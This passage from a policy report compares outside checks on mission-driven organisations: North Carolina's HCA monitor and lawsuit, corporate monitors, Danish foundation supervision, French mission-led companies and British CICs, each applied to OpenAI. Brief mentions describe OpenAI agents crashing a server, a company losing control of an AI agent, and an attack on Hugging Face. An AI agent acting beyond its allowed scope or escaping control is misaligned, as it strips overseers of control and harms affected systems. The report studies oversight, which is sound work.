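Stein sued on 14 December 2023, seven months before the monitor reported any potential breach. His successor, Jeff Jackson, has continued the case. The state says HCA cut emergency and cancer care so far that it effectively discontinued them. HCA answers that the contract is "silent as to the quantity or quality of services" (court filing quoted in Jones, *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*) and that only a complete end to a service would break the promise.

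Judge Julianna Earp ruled on 27 July 2026 that both readings were reasonable, so a trial must decide between them. She sided with the state on a narrower point, holding that HCA must make the services themselves available to patients. HCA had claimed that it only needed to supply the building, equipment and staff for doctors to use if they chose.

The evidence on staffing is serious but disputed. A nurse testified that each emergency nurse had three patients before the sale and now routinely had four, plus others in the hallways. In a new processing area, one or two nurses might look after 20 to 40 people. HCA replied that in intensive care it exceeded the recommended ratio fewer than four times a month, and that Mission had kept its official status as a trauma centre. The state pointed out that this status comes up for renewal only once every four years. Cancer specialists employed by the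 hospital saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and 10 a year later, after a group of doctors ended its contract with Mission. HCA says it could not control the doctors' decision.

Earp dismissed Stein's claim that HCA had failed to provide ear, nose and throat surgery around the clock, because the state could not point to any admissible evidence of gaps in 2023. A monitor with regular access to the surgeons' on-call schedules could have recorded any such gaps. The sources Earp listed for the opinion of the state's expert witness include affidavits from staff and patients, the inspectors' findings, and HCA's internal records of waiting times, but not the monitor's reports.

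In October 2026 HCA again asked for the case to be dismissed, arguing that the attorney general lacks the power to enforce a deal between two private parties (Fowler, *Hospital Operator Challenges NC AG's Power Over Merger*, 2026). Mayfield called this "grasping at straws" (North Carolina Health News, *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority*, 2026). HCA and Mission had both accepted the attorney general's right to enforce the contract in 2019. But Earp had described it as a right "afforded by contract", and HCA is now testing whether a contract is enough. California's attorney general is in a safer position with OpenAI because he also has authority over charities under state law.

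On 23 November, *NC AG Defends Suit Over Alleged Hospital Quality Shortfalls* (Price, 2026) described a filing in which the attorney general defended his power to sue. If HCA wins, Dogwood will have to decide whether to sue in its own name, which it has not done. If HCA loses, the case still has to go to trial. Either way, the ten-year promises run out in January 2029. A company has much less reason to keep a promise if it can make a dispute last for most of the promise's term.

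### Monitors in corporate settlements

Most experience with paid monitors in the United States comes from criminal investigations of companies. Prosecutors agree to suspend or drop a case if the company pays a fine and reforms, and some settlements require it to hire an outside monitor, often for two or three years. The company pays the monitor and usually proposes the candidates for the government to choose from.

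An early scandal concerned a monitor's selection and fees. In 2007 Zimmer, which makes artificial hips and knees, disclosed that it expected to pay between $28 million and $52 million to a firm run by John Ashcroft, a former US attorney general. Chris Christie, the federal prosecutor who had picked Ashcroft, used to work under him. The Justice Department responded in March 2008 with a memorandum in which Craig Morford, then its second-ranking official, told prosecutors to have a committee consider candidates and to get approval from senior officials.

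The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed these settlements in 2009. Companies told it that they were worried about the cost of monitors and the breadth of their investigations, and that they did not know whether the Justice Department would help resolve disputes. The auditors also found that the department had no measures of whether the settlements helped reduce corporate crime, so there is little evidence about whether monitors work.

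HCA does not pay the monitor under Dogwood's arrangement, which removes one source of influence. But HCA can reject a candidate, so a firm that wants more work of this kind has some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. The attorney general's right to reject candidates partly offsets this. At OpenAI, the 2025 agreement lets California choose experts at the Foundation's expense, but only for certain transactions.

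Monitors' reports in criminal settlements usually stay secret. After HSBC admitted in 2012 that it had failed to stop money laundering, a customer asked a court to publish the report by the bank's monitor. A judge agreed to release an edited version, but an appeals court overruled him in 2017 because the report was not a court document. The bank and the prosecutors had opposed publication because they feared that employees would speak less freely and that criminals would learn about weaknesses in the bank's controls. An AI company could make both arguments. The law professor Veronica Root Martinez argued in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) that the public should learn more about the results of monitoring. Affiliated Monitors' published reports on HCA suggest that a monitor can name a company's failures without identifying its sources.

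The Justice Department restricted its use of monitors in 2025. In May Matthew Galeotti, who led its Criminal Division, told prosecutors to impose a monitor only if the likely benefits outweighed the cost and the disruption to the business. Prosecutors also had to cap monitors' hourly rates and approve a budget. Companies had been complaining about the cost of monitors for more than 15 years. But the department also ended some existing monitorships early, including one at the mining and trading company Glencore. A monitor who depends on prosecutors can lose the job when their priorities change, but HCA must report to Dogwood, whoever is attorney general, for as long as its main promises last.

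## Denmark's public supervisor of foundations that own companies

HCA's monitor in North Carolina will lose most of its work when the company's main promises expire in 2029. In Denmark, a government agency supervises every foundation that controls a business for as long as the foundation exists, and its powers come from a statute rather than a contract. Such foundations control some of the country's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

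### A company owner that nobody owns

Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) describes a Danish foundation as a self-governing body whose assets the founder has given up irrevocably. A board runs it independently of the founder, and no outside person or company holds property rights in it. A commercial foundation either runs a business itself or holds a controlling stake in a company that does. Its charter sets out its purpose, how it chooses its board and how it uses its profits.

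Unlike an American charity, a commercial foundation need not have a public purpose. It can even favour the founder's family, but only relatives alive when the founder set it up and one generation after them (Retsinformation, *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, consolidated act of March 2025). Like a charity, it has no owner to oversee it. Denmark addressed this gap by introducing public supervision in its first general statutes on foundations, which took effect on 1 January 1985, according to a history that the law professor Rasmus Feldthusen wrote for the Carlsberg Foundation's 150th anniversary (Feldthusen (2026), in *Et rids over udviklingen i de civil- og skatteretlige regler*).

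The Novo Nordisk Foundation is probably the closest existing parallel to the OpenAI Foundation. Each has a stated purpose and controls one of the world's most valuable companies, while outside investors own most of that company. Through a wholly owned holding company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77 per cent of the votes in Novo Nordisk but only about 28 per cent of the capital, because its unlisted shares carry ten times as many votes as the listed shares. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI Group and appoints the company's directors through special shares.

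The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists partly to give the Novo companies a stable base and partly to support science and humanitarian work, so a decision that is good for the business usually serves the foundation's purpose too. But OpenAI's mission can require the company to give up revenue. Drug regulators must also approve Novo Nordisk's medicines, and the foundation does not have to judge whether they are safe.

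### What the supervisor can do

The Danish Business Authority, an agency of the business ministry, supervises Denmark's commercial foundations. The Novo Nordisk Foundation used to answer partly to the Ministry of Justice, whose Civil Affairs Agency supervised commercial foundations, according to an old page on the foundation's website, *Laws Governing Foundations in Denmark*. A late change to the 2014 bill, Erhvervs- og Vækstministeriet's *Ændringsforslag til forslag til lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, made the Business Authority the supervisor of all commercial foundations from December 2014.

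The authority can demand any information it needs, and foundations must send it a yearly list of everyone who received a grant. Its best source is probably the foundation's auditor, who must immediately report significant breaches of the law or the charter. The auditor must also report any well-founded suspicion that a board member or executive has become liable for conduct affecting the foundation or its companies. Under the 2025 text, the auditor did not have to report a breach that the foundation corrected immediately. The government's 2026 bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), removed that exception. Requiring reports of corrected breaches would matter at a company such as OpenAI, which patched a server its agents had crashed and resumed testing three days later.

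If these reports are not enough, the authority can appoint examiners to investigate the foundation's management or accounts. The examiners can require the foundation's leaders to give them the information they need about the whole group, including the companies the foundation controls, and they report in writing to the authority. The authority sets their fee and pays it at first, but the foundation bears the cost. The authority can also appoint a second auditor, paid in the same way, to work beside the one the board chose. The act also lets the authority charge foundations a fee for its general supervision. A supervisor funded this way does not have to ask a legislature for money each time it wants an expert.

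Any change to the charter needs the authority's consent, even if the charter lets the board change it alone. A board also needs consent before it carries out or takes part in an extraordinary step that might make the charter impossible to follow or threaten the foundation's survival. Selling a controlling stake in a company would surely count if the charter requires the foundation to keep it. The table compares these powers with those California's attorney general has over OpenAI.

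| Matter | Danish Business Authority | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can demand what it needs; auditors must report breaches | Regular meetings and "timely information", or subpoenas in an investigation |
| Experts at the foundation's cost | For any matter concerning the foundation's affairs | Only for transactions on the 21-day list |
| Changing the purpose | Must consent | Gets 21 days' notice |
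| Giving up control of the company | Must consent if the charter is at risk | Gets 21 days' notice |
| Correcting a breach | Can order it, with daily or weekly fines | Must go to court |
| Removing a director | Can do so itself, on listed grounds | Must go to court |

The listed grounds for removal are fairly narrow. Under the 2025 text, board members had to leave if they went bankrupt, behaved in a way that made them unworthy of the post, were ill for a long time, or proved unsuited to the work. The authority could remove anyone who should have left and didn't, and anyone who failed to meet the charter's requirements. The 2026 bill keeps these grounds in a single list. "Unsuited" is a flexible word, but removing a member merely for siding with the company too often would stretch its meaning. The authority can also order the board to dismiss an executive who is clearly unable to run the foundation,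 and it fills a vacant board seat when nobody fills it as the charter prescribes.

Foundations can appeal most of these decisions to an appeals board within four weeks, or go straight to the courts. They cannot appeal a demand for information or the appointment of examiners to the board, which gives them one fewer way to delay an inquiry. The trustees of the Bishop Estate in Hawaii spent years resisting a master who had a right of access but needed a judge to enforce it.

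The authority can give orders only for a breach of the act, of rules made under it, or of the charter. The act requires the board to serve only the foundation's purpose and interests, and breaking that rule is an offence punishable by a fine. In principle, an official could therefore order a board to stop neglecting its mission without first suing. But a poor decision within the charter is not a breach, and a charter as vague as "benefits all of humanity" would leave the authority with the same problem of interpretation as Ramarao's proposed board in California.

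The supervisor also has less power over a foundation's subsidiaries. It can instruct the foundation's board, but the act does not let it tell a subsidiary what to sell or when. Under Danish law, OpenAI's foundation would have needed permission to change its mission, and very likely also to give up the shares that appoint the company's directors, but the company could have released a model without permission.

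### A chair's fees

Most of the supervisor's work is more routine than these powers suggest. Fundats (2024), which covers Danish foundations, published a decision about Emilie og Peter Lunds Fond, whose chair did paid work for the foundation beyond a chair's usual duties. Danish law allows this only where there is a special need and the board asks for it. The board had not recorded its approval of the chair's fees in its minutes. It had based the fees on earlier years, adjusting them for extra work or rising prices.

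The case depended on a section of the act that bars board members from decisions about their own contracts with the foundation. According to the decision, a member with a conflict may neither vote on the matter nor take part in discussing it. Without minutes, a board can hardly show that its chair stayed out of the discussion, so the missing record mattered as much as the size of the fee.

The authority can reduce a board's fees to what is usual for the work and prudent for the foundation, and it can order a board to correct its procedures. It has continued to look at pay, and Henrik Steffensen, a partner at the accounting firm PwC, listed its inquiry into management pay in a briefing on the 2026 reforms (Steffensen, in *Nyeste lovgivning på fondsområdet*). The bill also tightened the rules. A chair or deputy chair may take on extra tasks only for a short time, and contracts with board members,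 their partners or businesses they control must be in writing, on market terms and attached to the minutes.

A supervisor can handle a case like this well because the evidence is in the minutes and the accounts. HCA's monitor likewise did best with promises it could check against a document. The rule also covers contracts with third parties in which a member has a substantial interest, but only if the foundation itself makes them, so it would have been little help with OpenAI's Cerebras contract.

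Until recently, outsiders had trouble learning how the authority used its powers. The act lets the minister withhold the supervisor's information from the public. In 2026 the authority opened a portal with its decisions on commercial foundations, according to Mondaq's *Improved Transparency For Foundations*. The article presents the portal mainly as a way for boards to predict the authority's rulings, but journalists and critics can use it too.

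### The code on sitting on both boards

The act limits overlap between a foundation and its company in three ways. The managers and directors of a subsidiary may not appoint members of the foundation's board, although some older foundations may let them choose a minority. The foundation's own executives may not make up a majority of its board. The foundation's chair may not be an executive of a subsidiary unless the authority makes an exception.

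None of these rules stops a person from sitting on both boards. Danish law would probably allow the overlap between OpenAI's two boards. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, could be an ordinary member of the foundation's board but could not chair it. Bret Taylor could chair both boards because he is not an executive of OpenAI.

The stricter guidance comes from a code of recommendations on running commercial foundations, written by the Committee on Foundation Governance, which the act provides for. Hjulmand Kaptain's *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management* explains that the recommendations start from the principle that the board's only duty is to the foundation's interests. The original code recommended that members of a foundation's board not also be directors or executives of its subsidiaries, except in a wholly owned holding company. The committee issued adjusted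 recommendations at the start of 2025, according to Moalem Weitemeyer's *New Recommendations On Foundation Governance (Commercial Foundations)* (2025).

Boards must "comply or explain", which means stating whether they follow each recommendation in the code and, if they don't, giving their reasons and saying what they do instead. The authority can order a board to provide a missing explanation, but it cannot reject one because it finds the reasons weak.

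A yearly explanation may do little to restrain a board that doesn't mind criticism. But it would have given the public more information than OpenAI's dual directors have, and the attorneys general and the press could compare it with what the directors did.

### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation tested the limits of this system in 2025. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, its share price had fallen steeply, and it had replaced its chief executive that summer. On 21 October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. The board had wanted to add new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation wanted much more extensive change. On 14 November shareholders elected a new board chaired by Lars Rebien Sørensen, who already chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief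 executive until 2016.

The foundation gave a commercial explanation for the change. Sørensen said the old board had been too slow to see how the American market was changing, and that he would be chair for two or three years while the company looked for a successor. One person would now lead both the company's board and the body that was supposed to hold it to account. Critics worried about the board's independence and about the other shareholders, who owned most of the capital but could not have changed the result.

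The supervisor appears to have played no part. Electing directors is an ordinary use of a shareholder's votes, so the foundation needed consent only if the change put its charter at risk. A plan to rescue the company's sales hardly did that. Sørensen's appointment was also lawful, because the act bars a foundation's chair from being an executive of a subsidiary but does not mention chairing the subsidiary's board. The appointment departed from the code's original advice on overlapping boards, which the foundation could do if it explained why.

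The episode is good evidence that a foundation with a minority of the capital can control a very large company. The foundation forced out most of the shareholder-elected directors, and their replacements were in place 24 days after the announcement. OpenAI's charity, by contrast, failed to remove the company's chief executive in 2023. But Novo's investors were unhappy with the company's results and had little reason to fight for the old board. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced directors to make the company earn less.

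The same speed is also a concern. A controlling foundation can put its own chair in charge of the company. Its board must then judge the company's performance with the person responsible for it in the room. Denmark's supervisor can require an explanation of this arrangement but was not designed to prevent it.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

Economists have studied foundation-owned companies for decades, partly because theory predicts that they should do badly. No owner gains personally from higher profits, and no outsider can buy control and replace poor managers. But earlier studies found that these companies were, on average, about as profitable as companies with ordinary investors.

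Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen tried to explain this in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) by comparing more than 100 Danish foundation-owned companies, using data from 2003 to 2008. They built a combined measure of "managerial distance", meaning how separate the foundation's board is from the people who run the company. Overlap between the foundation's board and the company's board reduces the distance. They found a strong positive correlation between distance and the company's economic performance. They interpret this to mean that a more distant board has to judge the company by its results, as an outside owner would, while a closer board gets drawn into defending management's decisions.

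This gives some support to the code's advice against overlapping boards, and to critics who want fewer dual directors at OpenAI. But the result is a correlation, and the company's performance may be the cause. A foundation may stand back because its company is doing well, or send in its own people because the company is in trouble, as happened at Novo Nordisk. The study also measures financial performance, and a foundation's board could judge profits well while neglecting a mission unrelated to them.

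Thomsen and three colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than others, borrowed less and survived longer. Such stability suits a mission that may take decades to fulfil. The findings don't prove that foundation ownership makes companies last longer, since founders tend to leave a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded.

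Neither study can show whether public supervision helps. Every Danish commercial foundation has been under it since 1985, so Denmark has no unsupervised group to compare them with. If the companies do well, the reason may be the supervisor, the founders' choice of companies, Danish tax rules or the habits of Danish boards. Tracking foundations before and after the authority intervened would give better evidence, and the new portal of decisions might eventually make that possible.

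### What depends on Danish law

Legislators elsewhere who copied the supervisor would also have to copy some of the law around it. The supervisor's power to refuse a change of charter depends on the founder having given up the assets for good. Employees can elect members of the foundation's board under rules borrowed from company law, so some insiders do not owe their seats to management. Other European countries also recognise foundations that own companies, but the nature and powers of their authorities "differ substantially", according to the European Law Institute's *ELI European Enterprise Foundations Model Law*. The Danish agency is therefore not a typical European model.

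A California version of the Danish law would face an obstacle in the internal affairs doctrine, as Ramarao's measure might have. Delaware could pass such a law for the OpenAI Foundation, but the state earns money from companies that choose to incorporate there, so it has reason to be careful about adding burdens.

Denmark has been loosening some of its rules. Until September 2026 the Business Authority needed the Civil Affairs Agency's agreement before it could let a foundation change its purpose or its use of profits. It now decides alone, according to *New Rules For Commercial Foundations* (2026) by the law firm Bech-Bruun. The amended act allows such a change only if the existing provision is impossible or difficult to follow, or has become inappropriate, and the firm says this test mostly restates existing practice. But under the notes to the new law, tax considerations may count as a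 reason for calling a purpose inappropriate, which the authorities had rarely accepted before. An AI laboratory could probably make at least as strong a case for dropping a promise to publish its research.

The reform also removed a second opinion from outside the business ministry. The minister, Martin Lidegaard, told parliament that the bill was mainly meant to ease burdens on commercial foundations (Lidegaard (2026), in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*). Most of the changes are modest, such as letting boards decide whether a grant requires an interim balance sheet. Still, Lidegaard is minister for business and competitiveness, and his ministry's agency supervises the owner of a company that was once worth more than Denmark's annual economic output.

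## Legal checks on purpose-driven companies in France and Britain

In France and Britain, a business can write a social purpose into its articles of association (its basic rules) and accept an outside check on that purpose without being controlled by a foundation. French companies hire a private auditor for this, while British ones answer to a public regulator. Denmark's supervisor, by contrast, oversees foundations and has little power over the companies they control.

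### How the French status works

France's 2019 Pacte law, a package of business reforms, lets an ordinary company declare itself a *société à mission*, or mission-led company, while keeping its legal form and shareholders. The company must state in its articles its purpose (*raison d'être*) and the social and environmental objectives it will pursue. It must also set up a mission committee, accept outside checks, and declare its status to the commercial court's registry.

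The number of purpose-driven companies (*sociétés à mission*) in France grew from 605 at the end of 2021 to 1,961 at the end of 2024, when they employed just over a million people, according to Boursorama's *Les entreprises à mission sont 2.000, un nombre doublé en deux ans*. Mediatico's *Sociétés à mission* (2026) put the number at 2,600 in November 2026. Most are small or medium-sized, but they include the postal service, La Poste.

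The mission committee must be separate from the company's governing bodies and include at least one employee (Yang Paya and Ziane, 2021). It can carry out the checks it thinks useful and obtain the documents it needs (Observatoire des sociétés à mission, *Portrait des sociétés à mission*, 2021). Companies with fewer than 50 employees don't need a committee, but nearly all of the 50 companies that the accounting firm KPMG (2023) studied had one.

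The law does not specify who appoints the committee's members or how to judge its work. The environmental association Orée (2026) reports that practitioners raised both gaps at a meeting. Most companies appoint members for one or two years, and the committees meet about twice a year, so a member might attend only two to four meetings per term. Some participants doubted that this was enough for outsiders to understand a complex business. OpenAI's part-time directors would have the same difficulty, though they have the advantage of sitting on the board.

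The verifier is an independent firm accredited by Cofrac, France's accreditation committee, or an equivalent European body. It is subject to the commercial code's conflict-of-interest rules. But the company chooses the firm, for up to six financial years at a time and twelve in total, according to Service-Public's *Business-to-Mission Status*, the government's guide for businesses. A firm that wants to be reappointed therefore has some reason to be lenient.

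The verifier must check the objectives at least every two years. The first check is due within 18 months of the company declaring its status, or 24 months for small companies, which can later ask for three years between checks (French Business Law, a website that reproduces the commercial code). The government's *Décret n° 2020-1 du 2 janvier 2020* (Journal officiel, 2020) entitles the verifier to see every company document useful for its opinion and to visit the company's premises. On paper, this is better access than the 2025 agreement gives California's attorney general at OpenAI. If the company has missed an objective, or the verifier cannot reach a conclusion, the opinion must explain why.

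### How a company can lose the status

A bad opinion has no automatic consequence. Someone has to go to court, and article L210-11 of the commercial code, which French Business Law also reproduces, sets out the route:

1. The company breaks one of the legal conditions, or the verifier concludes that it has not respected one or more of its objectives.
2. The public prosecutor, or "any interested person", applies to the president of the court in a fast-track procedure.
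3. The judge can order the company's legal representative to remove the words *société à mission* from all its documents and websites, if necessary with a financial penalty for delay.

French deputies first adopted a much narrower rule. *Amendement n° 2422*, by Dubost and Lescure, would have let a court act only if the mission committee had neglected its duties for two years in a row. The final law also lets a court act when a company misses an objective, so a company can now lose its purpose-driven status because of its performance.

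"Any interested person" is a far wider group than the holders of 2 per cent of the shares who can sue under Delaware law. A customer, a campaign group or a competitor might qualify, depending on how a judge reads the phrase. Under the article, however, the judge can only take away the label, and cannot order the company to meet the objective, compensate anyone or replace a director. Losing the label would matter much less to a company whose customers buy its products for other reasons than to a consultancy that uses it to win clients.

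### Missing opinions

A company must keep the verifier's opinion on its website for at least five years, but many do not publish it. *Hors-série : Nouveau rapport sur 5 années de société à mission*, from the French newsletter machineasens, gives the fullest count. It covers 537 companies that changed their articles between late 2019 and May 2022, a cut-off that seems to allow for the time before a first check is due. Of these, 24 per cent had published an opinion. Among companies that had included a mission from their founding, the figure was 13 per cent. The newsletter's writer, who signs as Vivien, thought that some companies had legitimate reasons for not publishing and that others were acting in bad faith.

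KPMG had already found in 2023 that 56 per cent of the reports it studied omitted the verifier's opinion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because KPMG's sample was small and covered reports instead of websites, but both suggest that companies often ignored the rule.

No public authority counts negative opinions. Of the opinions Vivien could find, 78 per cent were positive. That works out to about 28 companies without a positive opinion, out of roughly 129 that had published one. An opinion that isn't positive could mean that the company missed an objective or that the verifier couldn't reach a conclusion. A rate of around one in five is some evidence that verifiers are willing to criticise their clients. The true rate could be higher, because a company with a bad opinion has more reason to leave it off its website.

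The published opinions also differ in the assurance they give. *Avis de vérification de la qualité d'entreprise à mission* covers a company called Choose My Company for the year to September 2024. The verifier offered "moderate assurance" about past information, an auditor's term for a conclusion based on fewer tests than a full audit. The verifier also relied on the mission committee's report for the information it was checking, so a weak committee can weaken the verification.

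According to Avise (2024), an agency that supports social enterprises, one of the verifier's first aims is to help the company clarify its purpose and the issues it wants to address. A company with muddled objectives probably needs this advice, but a verifier who helped shape the objectives will find it awkward to report later that they were badly chosen. An association of mission-led companies has brought managers, verifiers and researchers together to write a common guide, which may make the checks more consistent.

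The same association published a study of the status's effects on 3 November 2026, with KPMG and the engineering school Mines Paris-PSL. A headline that day in Carenews' *Sociétés à mission* (2026), presumably about this study, called the status "a project accelerator" with little effect on performance. That would be a fairly candid result for an association of companies that hold the status, but it doesn't show how well verifiers do their work. Vivien's main recommendation was that the state make one authority responsible for monitoring mission-led companies, because nobody currently makes sure they follow the rules.

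### What the status did not protect at Danone

Danone, the food company, adopted the status in June 2020 with more than 99 per cent of votes cast in favour. In March 2021, its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change. Two investment funds, Bluebell Capital Partners and Artisan Partners, had pressed for new leadership because Danone was lagging behind rivals such as Nestlé.

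The French status does not affect who appoints or dismisses a company's leaders. Danone's mission committee had no vote on Faber's dismissal, and the first outside check was not due until around the end of 2021. The board could have dismissed him even if a verifier had already praised the company's progress.

The funds complained mainly about Danone's results and about one man holding both top jobs. Danone also kept its purpose-driven status after Faber left, so this was not a case of the mission losing to profit. A law that made it hard to dismiss chief executives who support the mission would also protect poor managers. But directors who had watched Faber's fall had good reason to put the share price first the next time it conflicted with a mission objective.

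In a report for the French responsible investment forum (FIR, 2023), Lionel Brun, who led its working group on the subject, warned that shareholders who demand the highest short-term return would "too often" prevail unless other investors organised against them. Shareholders can also remove the mission by amending the articles, which in a French public company takes two-thirds of the votes cast. OpenAI Group is better protected against this because it cannot change its mission without the Foundation's consent.

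### Britain's community interest companies

A community interest company, or CIC, is a limited company that must benefit a community. Parliament created the form for social enterprises in a 2004 act, and companies could use it from 2005. Under the act, a CIC cannot be a charity even if its purposes are charitable, so it lacks charities' tax advantages but has lighter rules. Recent examples include a repair workshop in Leicestershire and a network of outdoor swimming groups for people with poor mental health.

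A British community interest company must pass the community interest test, which asks whether a reasonable person might consider that its activities benefit the community. The test is easy to pass. The regulator applies it when a company registers and can apply it again later. Each year the directors must file a public report on what the company did for the community, how it consulted the people affected, and how much the directors earned.

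The lock on assets is much stricter. A CIC can transfer property only at full value or to a charity or another body with a similar lock, and anything left when the company closes goes to the same kind of body. CICs with shares can pay dividends, but private investors can normally receive no more than 35 per cent of distributable profits. California's officials spent about three years establishing what Blue Cross owed the public, whereas a CIC's founders accept these obligations when they set up the company.

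The Regulator of Community Interest Companies, an official appointed by a government minister, enforces these rules. The regulator can investigate a company, order an audit, appoint or remove directors, put in a manager, and ask a court to wind the company up. A member of the regulator's staff, the Official Property Holder, can take a company's assets into safekeeping. The act limits most of these powers to cases such as when a company is mismanaged, its assets are at risk, or it no longer benefits its community, and the regulator should use them only as far as public confidence in CICs requires.

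### Strong powers, no investigations

The *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) shows that the British regulator of community interest companies (CICs) received 36 complaints and opened no formal investigations in the year to March 2025, with 37,081 companies on its register. *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* (Preston, 2026), a comment article for the charity news site Civil Society, found that earlier annual reports recorded no investigations either. The 2022–23 report called the lack of investigations "a fantastic achievement". Without an investigation, the regulator is very unlikely to have removed a director.

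The regulator says there was no need. Most community interest companies are small, and one that fails usually just closes (3,832 closed that year). A letter from an official who can dismiss directors may also settle a problem before it becomes a case, and the annual report would not show that.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The CIC regulator recorded no complaints about fundraising in 2024–25, but the Fundraising Regulator, a separate body that enforces a code of practice for people who collect donations, received 73 about CICs in the year to August 2025. Civil Society's *Seven fundraising code breaches found at homelessness CIC* (2026) reports that the Fundraising Regulator later found seven breaches at a homelessness company. Civil Society's *Code breaches found at two CICs over licenses and fundraiser behaviour* (2026) reports that the director of two companies that had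 collected money without licences never answered the Fundraising Regulator's messages. The CIC regulator has the power to remove a director like that. Preston suspects that the CIC regulator receives so few complaints because most people don't know it exists, which seems the most likely explanation.

The office also has very little money. It spent £380,212 in 2024–25, or about £10 for each company on the register, compared with roughly £220 per charity at the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Nine staff support the regulator, who is also the chief executive of Companies House, the agency that registers all British companies. They handled 8,376 approvals and 23,202 annual reports that year, about 125 documents every working day, so they cannot have examined most of them closely. The office's income comes from a £15 fee for each filing, and it collected about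 £93,000 more than it spent, enough to pay for a few investigations.

In March 2025 the British government proposed merging the Community Interest Companies regulator into Companies House to cut the cost of regulation (Martin, 2025, *Proposal to merge Community Interest Companies regulator with Companies House*). Peter Holbrook, who runs the trade body Social Enterprise UK, told Preston that investment in oversight "seems to have shrunk" while the number of companies grew.

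### Comparing the two checks

| | French mission-led company | British community interest company |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A private firm that the company chooses | A public regulator |
| What it checks | Progress on objectives the company wrote | A minimum of community benefit, and the lock on assets |
| When | Usually every two years | At registration, through annual reports, and after complaints |
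| Strongest sanction | A court removes the label | The regulator replaces directors, or a court closes the company |
| Main weakness in practice | Most companies in the largest count published no opinion | No formal investigation in recent years |

The French check can be far more demanding, because a company may set itself objectives that no regulator would impose. But it also favors companies that make cautious promises, because the verifier measures each company against its own words. A company that promises to halve its emissions may fail, while a rival that vaguely promises to "reduce its footprint" will pass. An outsider who compares the two opinions could easily conclude that the second company is doing better.

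Britain's regulator applies the same minimum standard to every community interest company, so a company cannot weaken it by redrafting its articles. But almost any useful activity meets the standard, and the regulator does not assess how well a company does its job. OpenAI would probably pass the community interest test easily. The 35 per cent limit on dividends would be a much greater obstacle, because investors would hardly have supplied the billions that OpenAI has raised if they could take out only a minority of the profits.

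Ramarao's proposed California measure would have combined parts of both systems by having a state board certify each year that a company was keeping its own promises. The French experience suggests that the board would have needed to publish a list of companies without a valid certificate, or the public would not have noticed when a certificate was missing. The British experience suggests that it would have needed money for investigators as well as for processing forms.

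### OpenAI's mission as a set of objectives

French companies often adopt a broad purpose and then break it into about four objectives. Médiamétrie, which measures audiences for French broadcasters, became a mission-led company in 2026. Its purpose is to do this rigorously and transparently, in support of the media and democratic life. La Lettre Pro's *Médiamétrie adopte le statut de Société à Mission* lists four objectives, including fair representation of the market's different players in decisions about measurement. Although a verifier cannot audit support for "democratic life", they can check representation by finding out who sits on a committee.

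OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity could go through the same process. These three objectives are invented, but they draw on problems from OpenAI's first year under its new structure.

| Possible objective | What a verifier could examine | What the verifier would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Release no new frontier model until the Safety and Security Committee has reviewed it, and none that the committee has refused | Release dates, committee minutes, test results | Whether the committee judged the risk correctly |
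| Tell the committee within three days whenever the company loses control of an AI agent | Incident logs, compared with the committee's papers | Incidents that staff did not recognise or write down |
| Offer a free version of ChatGPT worldwide and increase its use in poor countries every year | Numbers of users by country | Whether those people are better off, and who loses work or power |

The second objective would have been useful in 2026, when California's attorney general said he needed subpoenas to learn about OpenAI's incidents. A verifier could have asked for the log and counted how many incidents had reached the committee. But if OpenAI Group had taken the French status when it was formed in October 2025, its first check could have come as late as April 2027, nine months after the attack on Hugging Face. An AI company would need checks several times a year.

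Under the first objective, the verifier would check records rather than judge whether a model was safe. That is still an improvement, because the verifier could confirm that the committee had seen the right documents and that the company had obeyed the committee. But if the committee approved a dangerous model after a proper review, the verifier's opinion would be positive.

The third leaves out most of the mission. The number of people who use ChatGPT is little indication of whether AGI will benefit them, and the word "all" covers people who never use it. OpenAI could meet the objective every year while the gains from its technology went to a small group of shareholders. Avise reported that French verifiers were still debating how to measure effects over time and intangible objectives, and OpenAI's mission raises both problems.

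Some commitments also cannot be checked from past records. OpenAI's Charter would have it stop competing and help a rival in a situation that may arise once or never, so a verifier would have nothing to examine before it arises. OpenAI could adopt a related objective requiring its directors to record each year how close they think their rivals are and why the company is still competing. The verifier could confirm that the directors had done so and what evidence they had, but it would have no good way to tell whether their conclusion was right.

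OpenAI's directors would also choose the objectives, and could later claim that a positive opinion proved the company was fulfilling its mission, especially if the objectives left out the hardest parts. Letting someone else, such as the attorneys general, approve the list and any later changes would partly solve this problem. Access to documents would help the verifier a good deal in checking factual promises. Not For Private Gain could only presume that OpenAI was keeping many of its commitments, but a firm with the right to read the company's records could probably have found out within a few weeks whether it was keeping several of them.

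## Monitors invited in by the company

French law requires mission-led companies to have a verifier but lets them choose it. Dow Jones in 2007, DeepMind Health in 2016 and OpenAI in 2026 accepted outside monitors that no statute required. Each did so when it needed someone's trust, and each kept some power to change the arrangement later.

### The Wall Street Journal's special committee

In 2007 Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bid for Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones, feared that Murdoch would interfere with the paper, so News Corp offered to let an outside committee protect the paper's editors. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Muzzling Murdoch* (2007) pointed out the irony that the Journal's opinion pages championed free markets, yet both sides were now admitting that market forces would not stop Murdoch from meddling.

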